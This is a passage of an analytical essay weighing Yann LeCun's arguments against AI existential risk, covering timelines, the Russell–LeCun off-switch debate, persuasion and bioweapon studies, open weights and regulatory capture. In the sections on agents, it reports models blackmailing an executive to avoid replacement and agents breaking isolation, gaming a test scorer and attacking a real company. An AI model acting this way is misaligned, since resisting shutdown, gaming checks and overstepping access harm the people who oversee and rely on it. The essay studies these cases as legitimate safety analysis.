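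A shorter timeline doesn't refute gradualism, because progress can be both quick and continuous, but it does leave fewer chances to correct a mistake. Suppose engineers take a year to notice, diagnose and repair a fault in a guardrail. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, as it did in METR's original data, systems can handle tasks 3.3 times as long by the time the repair is ready. If the length doubles twice as fast, they can handle tasks nearly 11 times as long, and the system the engineers repaired hardly resembles the current one, even though no single "event" separates the two.

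LeCun said in 2025 that starting from "a rat or a cat" would give people "some time to figure out how to make those systems safe". He didn't say how much time they would need. His argument depends more on whether people can make the systems safe as fast as they improve than on whether progress comes in one jump.

### When AI does the research

LeCun's gradualism also assumes that research will continue at roughly its present pace, and the size of any speedup from AI became actively disputed in 2026. If each generation of AI would take 12 months to develop at today's pace, but each one makes research on the next 25% faster, ten generations would take about 54 months instead of 120. If each generation is also 25% harder to develop than the last, the two effects cancel and ten generations still take 120 months.

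In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

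The evidence on the other side includes the agents' rejected results in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, and the human help that OpenAI's "research intern" often needed. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because an AI can lead a large share of the work inside a company while people choose the questions and discard the bad answers.

The disagreement is largely about what limits the speed of research. If engineering takes up 60% of a project and agents do it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast engineering would only raise that to 2.5, because the remaining 40% would take as long as before. People who expect runaway progress must therefore assume that AI will also take over judgement and experimental design, or that the slow part of research is smaller than it looks.

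LeCun can also reply that LLMs are a dead end, so working on them faster won't lead to human-level AI. But this is separate from his argument that research is slow. Even if a shortage of good ideas limits researchers, LLMs could still help them enough to halve his timeline.

### Orangutans and elephants

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the argument about dominance in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argued that it does not determine what the goal is. In their account, animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them, but AI did not evolve that way and so has no such instinct unless somebody builds one in.

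LeCun and Zador argued that people tend to miss this because intelligence helped our ancestors dominate others and have offspring. If we had evolved from elephants, we might connect intelligence with cooperation instead. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight because only the strongest mate. The two took this as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

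Most of their opponents accept this definition. People who fear AI use the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, to argue that a very clever machine could have a very bad goal. LeCun and Zador used nearly the same idea to argue that a very clever machine needn't want power. Both inferences are sound, and which one matters depends on the goals that machines end up with.

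The animal examples support LeCun's argument less than he suggests. In 2024 he told Fridman that the wish to dominate is specific to social species, but female elephants are highly social and show little of it. Male orangutans live mostly alone, yet the 2019 article mentions that they sometimes fight over females. A simpler explanation for all these cases is that animals fight when fighting gets them something they want, which is close to what LeCun's critics say about machines.

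### Fetching the coffee

LeCun had conceded part of their case a few weeks before the article appeared, when he described HAL 9000 to Fridman as killing without any wish to rule anyone.

The same point came up when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the discussion that followed. A commenter, Elliot Olds, wrote that the people worried about AI thought power and survival would help it achieve almost any goal, and didn't expect it to want power for its own sake. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, because then it would stop making money. He said he had never seen LeCun address this directly.

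Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made the point with a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and the best strategy is the one with the highest expected reward. Russell's agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

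Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p. The agent's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button whenever p is above zero, although nobody has given it hatred, ambition or an instinct for survival.

LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them idiotic goals without safeguards. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes cause deaths: "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" The robot's designers would include safeguards and a way to add more, he said, and the robot would have no reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee. He added that the robot would be vulnerable to physical attack,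 as people are to viruses, and that a machine built specifically to stop it would win.

He is right in the toy model, where adding one term to the reward solves the problem. With a penalty of c for pressing the button, the agent's reward for pressing is 1 − c, and it leaves the human alone if c is larger than p.

Zador then unintentionally showed why one term may not be enough. He objected that killing people is a poor strategy for a robot because they fight back, and that an all-powerful robot would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wanted to prevent a robot that nobody can switch off. A penalty for attacking the human doesn't stop the robot from using the force field, which would bring its reward back up to 1. Engineers can penalise that too, but they would then have to anticipate the next workaround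 before the robot finds it.

Adding safeguards later faces the same problem. Suppose the human is about to give the agent a new goal instead of switching it off. The coffee goes undelivered either way, so an agent still acting on its old goal has the same reason to interfere. LeCun said people would control machines more easily than they control each other because they can "physically modify their firmware", but that assumes the machine won't interfere. His point about the delivered coffee holds for tasks with a clear end, but making money on the stock market has no such end.

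LeCun also cited orangutans as evidence that goals that are only means to an end are not powerful drives. If they were, he asked, why don't orangutans dominate each other? One possible answer is that orangutans have little to gain from it. A planning system also may not have stronger and weaker drives in this sense. It takes whichever step it calculates to be best, even if that step is only a means to an end.

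Russell also said that companies build machines with the wrong goals all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his case, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it proved his own, because the company noticed the side effects and changed the objective. The episode shows both that clever people make this mistake and that they can undo it when the system can't resist being changed.

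LeCun made the same point by comparing AI to cars and planes. In one comment he asked who would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. In another he acknowledged that there would be mistakes, as with early cars that had no seat belts and early jetliners that lost their wings.

Bengio, who moderated as much as he argued, thought the disagreement might be about how much risk each man would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. The number was only an illustration, but a one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, so the remaining 0.1% is worth arguing about.

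Bengio also disagreed with LeCun on a technical matter. LeCun suggested that if an AI could outwit the people setting its objectives, those people could build an equally powerful AI to set the objectives instead. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. Bengio answered that networks trained to judge others tend to be biased, and that a generator optimised against a fixed judge goes wrong. He preferred Russell's proposal that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, and so avoid actions that might hurt them.

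LeCun ended by saying he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objective was both bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Bengio replied that more capable agents exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time and warning to react. The argument about motives therefore also depended on how gradually AI would arrive.

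### The Munk Debate

Bengio's own timeline shortened after that. In 2019 he had agreed that such machines were "not for tomorrow". On 22 June 2023, in Toronto, he and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it before a full house at Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

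Von Wendt (2023) summarised what each speaker said in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, and called himself "heavily biased" towards Bengio's side. By his account, Bengio expected superintelligence in 5 to 20 years and had changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. LeCun said extinction from AI was about as likely as extinction from an asteroid, a risk Tegmark took to be about one in 100 million. LeCun also repeated that people would make AI docile and that intelligence is unrelated to dominance.

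LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, though important parts were still missing, while Mitchell did not think it was possible that soon. Listeners could vote with them either because they doubted superintelligence was coming or because they expected it to be safe.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion that AI research posed an existential threat, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it, according to a comment on von Wendt's post that gave the organisers' updated results. Von Wendt had first reported 61% to 39%. LeCun's side won under the rules because it had gained support, though most voters still supported the motion.

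We can learn very little from the result about whose arguments were better. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and von Wendt didn't know how many people had replied. If the replies had been a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points, as large as the swing. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the totals don't show how many people did. They would be the same if 20% had moved towards LeCun and 17% away.

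### What agents have done since

In 2019 LeCun could tell Russell that no AI system was really autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems could not depart from their task. LLM agents have changed that, and researchers can now observe what they do when a goal and an instruction conflict.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic's researchers, tested 16 models from several developers as agents inside fictional companies. The agents had harmless business goals and could send email. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a model serving a different goal. It also reads that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

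Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it. The blackmail practically disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. This is the pattern Olds and Russell described, in which a system protects itself because somebody is about to interfere with what it is doing.

However, the setting was highly artificial. The researchers had placed the compromising emails right beside the threat and left the agent few other ways to succeed, and they knew of no such case in real use. A model might have treated the scenario as a story in which it was obviously meant to use the affair. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

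The experiment doesn't show whether the models were reasoning from a goal or imitating people. Either possibility weakens the premise that a drive has to be hardwired. An LLM learns from text written by people, who don't want to be replaced, and it may pick up the behaviour without any engineer choosing to include it.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a real company. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining it. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack,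 although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that some also wanted credentials or shared infrastructure, and that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The investigators had to delegate much of their reading to often unreliable AI agents, so the exact proportions of these motives are uncertain.

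Much of this fits LeCun's account. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the findings show no sign that they sought to rule anyone. The test's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and the isolation between agents failed, so it is fair to blame poor engineering. All of the agents were LLMs, which LeCun had called uncontrollable two years earlier. Some sacrificed their own runs to get information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct.

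But his critics had never claimed that a survival instinct was necessary. The agents attacked a real company because doing so helped with a task, and some of them sought resources for the same reason. This is a modest form of instrumental convergence, though a coffee robot that cared only about its own reward wouldn't have sacrificed itself for others. LeCun answered in 2019 that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards, but OpenAI's engineers are not stupid and their safeguards still failed. OpenAI itself described the model most involved as "highly persistent". Companies may want agents that obey, but they also want agents that keep going when they meet obstacles, and the second incentive can work against the first.

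The weight each reading deserves depends partly on why the models behaved like this. Repairing a leaky test environment might be enough, but probably not if training rewarded the models for cheating. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggested removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

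The incident supports LeCun's gradualism in one way, since a serious failure came while the systems were still weak enough for people to stop them, and nobody died. But according to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. If the company knew at the time, it had two months' warning from a small failure, and that wasn't enough to prevent a larger one. If it found out only later, engineers can miss small failures, and they can't learn from the ones they miss.

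## Misuse, defensive AI and the danger of a few companies in control

LeCun relies on defensive AI as well as guardrails and early warnings. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that many groups would build AI and that some would make it controllable. If another system went rogue, people could use the controllable ones against it, which he described as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He gave much the same answer about people who use AI to do harm, saying on Fridman's podcast that bad people exist but won't have better technology than the good people.

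LeCun was much more worried that a few companies would end up controlling everyone's AI, and through it most of what people read and hear. He wants powerful AI to be available to as many people as possible, which is only safe if defenders can cope with the attackers who will have it too.

### The AI police

LeCun cited history, in which progress in one place brings a countermeasure in another, a pattern he called "a cat and mouse game". He may be right about the long run, but people get hurt between the attack and the countermeasure, and the amount of harm depends largely on how long the countermeasure takes.

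The best current evidence comes from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, much as METR does for software engineering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. An updated Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. Those networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so the results don't show how it would do against a company that was actively defending itself.

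The same skills also help defenders find flaws and repair them. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected software makers so that they could fix their products before hackers and hostile governments had similar tools. A Techdirt article describes Microsoft racing to repair the weaknesses Mythos found. When an engineer at an internal meeting asked whether the model had lived up to the hype, a manager said yes. This is close to what LeCun means by good AI protecting people from bad AI. But the defenders had a head start only because Anthropic hadn't released the model to everyone. If it had published the weights, attackers could have downloaded them on the same day.

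Open models have lagged the best closed ones by some months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months lets defenders with the best closed model handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those attackers can handle with an open one.

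That lead is useful, but a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get every customer to install it. If this takes nine months and attackers catch up in five, customers are exposed for four months. The gap may not keep narrowing, though. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer open model, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

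Defence can therefore keep pace when defenders get a new capability first and can repair their systems before attackers catch up. LeCun's weaker condition, that attackers have nothing better than defenders do, isn't enough by itself, because an attacker needs only one weakness that defenders haven't fixed.

AI police may also have the same flaws as the rogue AI they are meant to stop, because developers train their models in similar ways. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. Software makers were using models from the same line for defence. LeCun can reply that these are LLMs, and that his AI police would be objective-driven systems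 with guardrails. But nobody has built those systems yet, and the LLMs they would have to police are already in use.

### A spam filter for persuasion

Fridman asked LeCun whether an AI that could convince anyone of anything would resemble a nuclear weapon. LeCun said no. If Vladimir Putin's people built a system to talk to every American before an election, he said, it would reach only their AI assistants, which would be at least as smart. Each assistant would recognise the attempt and put the messages in a folder its user never opens, as an email program does with spam.

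Researchers from AISI, Oxford and two other universities have since measured how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

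The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
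|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten the debaters, and let them see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

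The AI seems to have won by writing more. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were wrong.

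Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test a filtering assistant, so their results don't refute LeCun. In some ways they support him, since people did badly at the job he wants to give the assistant. And if the AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, an assistant that checked each message and cut it to 50 words might remove much of that advantage. A warning alone wouldn't be enough, because the researchers cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

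An assistant that blocks messages will also make mistakes, and they matter more in politics than in email. Hardly anyone wants spam, but people disagree about which political arguments are manipulative. Suppose 1% of political messages are manipulative, and an assistant blocks 99% of those and 2% of the legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it hides 99 manipulative ones and 198 legitimate ones. Two-thirds of the messages it hides are ones the user should have seen but doesn't know exist.

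The persuader could also be the assistant itself, which a user trusts and talks to every day, an advantage no foreign propagandist has. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions it can be used to argue for. LeCun's spam filter would also let those suppliers control what people don't see. This makes his fear of concentration more serious, and he would say it's the reason to have many assistants from many sources.

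None of this amounts to the mind control that Fridman imagined. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. Participants had also been paid for their attention. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a stranger that long. The study leaves open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

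### Biological weapons and the search engine

On biological weapons, Fridman proposed judging the risk by whether an LLM makes building one any easier than a search engine does. LeCun answered that a growing number of studies suggested it didn't help someone who already had a search engine and a library. He also thought that following instructions was harder than getting them. Even with a precise list of steps for building a rocket engine, he said, a team of 50 experienced engineers would blow up a dozen before one worked.

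He added that not even countries had used biological weapons, because they couldn't protect their own people from them. He was wrong about the history, since the Japanese army used them in China during the Second World War. The risk to its own people also wouldn't deter a group that didn't care whom it killed.

The largest public trial so far supports his point about practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model stages of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and the leading LLMs, with the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests turned off. Staff who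 judged the results didn't know which participants had used LLMs. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs may have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, as one would expect if watching someone's hands teaches things that text doesn't.

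LeCun's comparison with a search engine has held up less well. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, but LeCun said a search engine was just as good for writing one.

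The models in the trial are also out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. In June 2026 Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it still judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The trial, by contrast, tested novices. An LLM may help experts more than beginners, because someone with training can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. LeCun's argument about laboratory skill doesn't cover people who already have it.

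### The danger he ranked first

LeCun told Fridman that he saw the concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, in smart glasses or in place of search engines. He said these systems would then hold "all human knowledge", and he doesn't want a handful of companies on the American West Coast to control it.

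The subject came up because Google's Gemini had just caused a scandal by producing pictures of a black George Washington and, according to Fridman, refusing to describe the protester who stood in front of the tanks at Tiananmen Square. LeCun said a big company has to avoid offending too many customers; he didn't blame the politics of Google's engineers. He also said no company can build an unbiased system, because people disagree about what bias is. Democracies faced the same problem with newspapers and answered it with a free and diverse press rather than one perfectly fair paper.

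He wants the same for AI assistants. Training a base model, the general-purpose LLM on which developers build products, costs so much that only a few companies can do it properly. But if some of them publish the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. LeCun gave three examples:

- In France, he said, the government would never accept that three West Coast companies controlled its citizens' "digital diet", however good their intentions.
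- In India, the founder of the technology company Infosys was paying for a project to make Meta's Llama 2 speak all 22 official languages.
- In Senegal, where there are few doctors, his former colleague Moustapha Cissé wanted LLMs to give people medical information in local languages.

The Indian and Senegalese projects are good examples of why open weights are useful, since a company in California has little commercial reason to serve small language groups well. LeCun gave no results for either project, but fine-tuning an open model is a plausible way to serve those groups. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

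LeCun's remedy fits the French example less well, because that example is about power and Llama also comes from a West Coast company. A French ministry that ran Llama on its own computers would gain some independence, since Meta couldn't read its data, change the model or switch it off. But it would still depend on Meta for the next version and for the choices built into the current one. The result might resemble a country with hundreds of newspapers that all buy their foreign news from the same three agencies. The diversity LeCun wants would depend on a few very rich firms continuing to give away models that are very expensive to make.

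By mid-2026 there were more such firms than LeCun's opponents might have expected, and several leading open models came from China. This supports his view that no company can keep a breakthrough to itself, though it may not reassure a French official who worries about foreign control.

Another weakness of the comparison with the press is that a newspaper gives its readers information and opinions, while a model can also do things for them, including break into computers. Most democracies protect free speech much more strongly than access to dangerous tools. LeCun accepted that there must be limits, as there are to speech, and suggested guardrails that every system would share. But people who have a model's weights can remove its guardrails.

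Many people who fear human extinction also fear concentrated power, so they mainly dispute LeCun's claim that concentrated power is the "much bigger" danger. That claim depends on his other arguments. If extinction by AI is about as likely as extinction by asteroid, as he said in the Munk Debate, almost any realistic threat to democracy is worse. But even a 1% chance of extinction would make "much bigger" very hard to defend.

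### Weights that nobody can recall

The company behind a closed model can watch how people use it, ban an attacker, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI writes that these options are "lost permanently" after an open release, because anyone can keep a copy and run it in private. Its testers found that safeguards barely hindered their work on recent open models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

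Developers can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so there is less for anyone to unlock. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo the protection.

A company can publish a closed model later, but it can't take the model back once it's published. So when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, waiting has some value, even if the model turns out to have been harmless. LeCun could answer that waiting can be irreversible too, because a few companies may become so entrenched in the meantime that nobody can compete with them. He also likes open weights partly because a supplier can't withdraw them when a government or an advertiser complains.

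A delay would partly address both concerns. Developers could give a new model to defenders first and publish its weights once the most serious flaws were fixed. Open models already lag behind closed ones, which has roughly this effect, although nobody planned the lag and it may be too short. LeCun's argument is much stronger against keeping models closed permanently than against a six-month delay.

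### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun thinks some of the people who want AI kept "under lock and key" have a commercial motive. The accusation of regulatory capture here is that AI companies frighten politicians into passing rules that their rivals can't meet. The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the body that regulates it.

His best-known use of it came in November 2025. On the 13th, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a large hacking campaign against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* reported the company's statement that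 AI did 80–90% of the work and that four intrusions succeeded. The newsletter article *Agentic espionage* adds that there were roughly 30 targets and that people made only four to six critical decisions.

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded that AI would "destroy us" if regulating it didn't become a national priority. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He added that these people were using "dubious studies" to scare everyone so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

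In those two sentences, LeCun doesn't name Anthropic or claim that the attack never happened. In context, though, he can hardly have meant any company but Anthropic, and The Decoder understood him that way in *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He also reposted a commentator who had asked Claude whether Anthropic's paper contained any evidence that the Chinese state was involved. That is a fair question about who was behind the campaign, but it has little bearing on how much of the work AI did.

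A month earlier, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the claims.

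LeCun is right that Anthropic has an interest here, since a law requiring developers to monitor users and cut off attackers would be easy for it to obey and impossible for anyone who publishes weights. But a company can profit from a warning that is true. The announcement also reflected badly on closed models, because it revealed that spies had used one successfully. AISI, which doesn't sell AI, has since found that models' hacking abilities are growing quickly. Its tests can't confirm Anthropic's account of this campaign, but they make it harder to dismiss the general danger as a sales pitch.

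Anthropic could disrupt the campaign because the attackers were using a closed model through a service it controlled. If they had run an open model on their own machines, no developer could have cut them off.

LeCun kept making the argument after he left Meta. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, summarised part of his keynote at the UN's 2026 Open Source Week as saying that fears about AI are overblown, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source alternatives. But when LeCun answered Murphy, he still worked for a company that had released open models and lobbied over the rules for them, so a reader who discounts Anthropic's warning because of its business interests should also discount LeCun's reply.

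## How far he spoke for Meta, 2019 to 2024

The size of that discount depends on whether LeCun was speaking for himself or for Meta. He would have been speaking for Meta if he had a say in its policy, the company chose him to present that policy, and its formal positions matched his. All three were true to some degree on open models. But Meta never formally adopted his view on extinction, and it promised twice, in 2023 and 2024, to guard against dangers he dismissed.

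### What he could decide

LeCun described his job most precisely in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), written for a US Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 19 September 2023. He told the senators that he set directions for AI research, advised Meta on AI strategy and provided "thought leadership", and that his work did "not involve developing products or policies". (He also gave 2018 as the year he stopped directing FAIR, which fits the later of the two dates he had implied to Fridman.) In December 2024 he said more bluntly, "I don't do policy at Meta", in the On With Kara Swisher episode *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source* (2024).

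LeCun had stopped running FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, six years before Swisher, a technology journalist, introduced him as overseeing one of the best-funded AI research organisations anywhere. By then a separate division, GenAI, was responsible for Llama, Meta's family of LLMs.

LeCun did settle one policy before he joined Facebook, by making openness a condition of taking the job. He told Swisher that when Mark Zuckerberg asked him in 2013 to create a laboratory, he set three conditions: he would stay in New York, he would keep his professorship, and the laboratory would publish all its research and release its code. Zuckerberg accepted them all and said that Facebook already released the code for its own platform.

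But that agreement covered papers and software, and the later dispute was about weights. LeCun explained the difference at the Senate hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, lightly edited). He said Llama's code was "very simple and not particularly innovative", while the trained weights were expensive and only large companies could produce them. A promise to publish code doesn't oblige a company to release the weights.

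In February 2023, Meta first offered Llama only to researchers who applied for it. LeCun told Swisher that businesses then pressed the company to release the next version openly, and that Meta debated this for several months. About 40 people, from Zuckerberg down, met for two hours every week to discuss safety, the law and other questions. Zuckerberg then decided to release Llama 2 and told them to work out how.

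By his own account, LeCun took part in the debate but didn't make the decision. He may have had more influence than being one of 40 people in a meeting suggests, because he had spent years building a laboratory that released its work and hiring people who expected it to. His account gives no way to measure that influence, but it does show that Meta could have overruled him.

### When Meta put him forward

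The Senate hearing is the clearest case of LeCun appearing on Meta's behalf. The other two witnesses were academics, so he was the only one from a company that built AI. Parts of his written testimony read like corporate publicity. He lists the five "pillars" of Meta's work on responsible AI, including privacy and fairness, and explains why "we" had joined a set of safety commitments at the White House.

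He left most of this out of the shorter statement he read aloud, perhaps only to save time. Both versions allowed a role for both proprietary and open models, but aloud he went slightly further, adding that an open model "should be the foundation" for the industry.

When senators asked about laws, LeCun quickly stopped speaking for Meta. Ron Wyden asked whether "your company" could support his bill to make firms test their AI for harmful bias. LeCun replied that he didn't know the details but that the principles matched his own thinking and Meta's, and he offered to put Wyden in touch with the people who handled legislation. He made similar offers when Wyden asked about accountability in government and when Angus King asked about Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He told Mike Rounds that his knowledge of the European Union's AI bill was "too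 superficial" to say more.

Mark Warner, the committee's chair, said that Congress had done nothing about social media even though the companies had said they would accept rules. LeCun said he wasn't aware of that. Meta had spent years advertising its support for new internet regulation, so a company lobbyist would have known.

The written testimony doesn't mention human extinction. Late in the hearing, Warner worried that a badly programmed system might be one step away from HAL. LeCun answered that regulators already check products such as driving assistance systems, that defenders have more resources than attackers, and that he was working on AI that would be easier to control. This was his most official appearance for Meta, and he didn't argue that machines have no wish to dominate or that fears of a takeover are ridiculous, as he was doing on podcasts that year.

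Meta also had other people to speak for it. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, represented it at the White House in July 2023, and Zuckerberg attended a closed Senate forum on AI the week before LeCun testified. The company promoted LeCun's research, but its 2022 preview of his design was about how machines might learn and plan.

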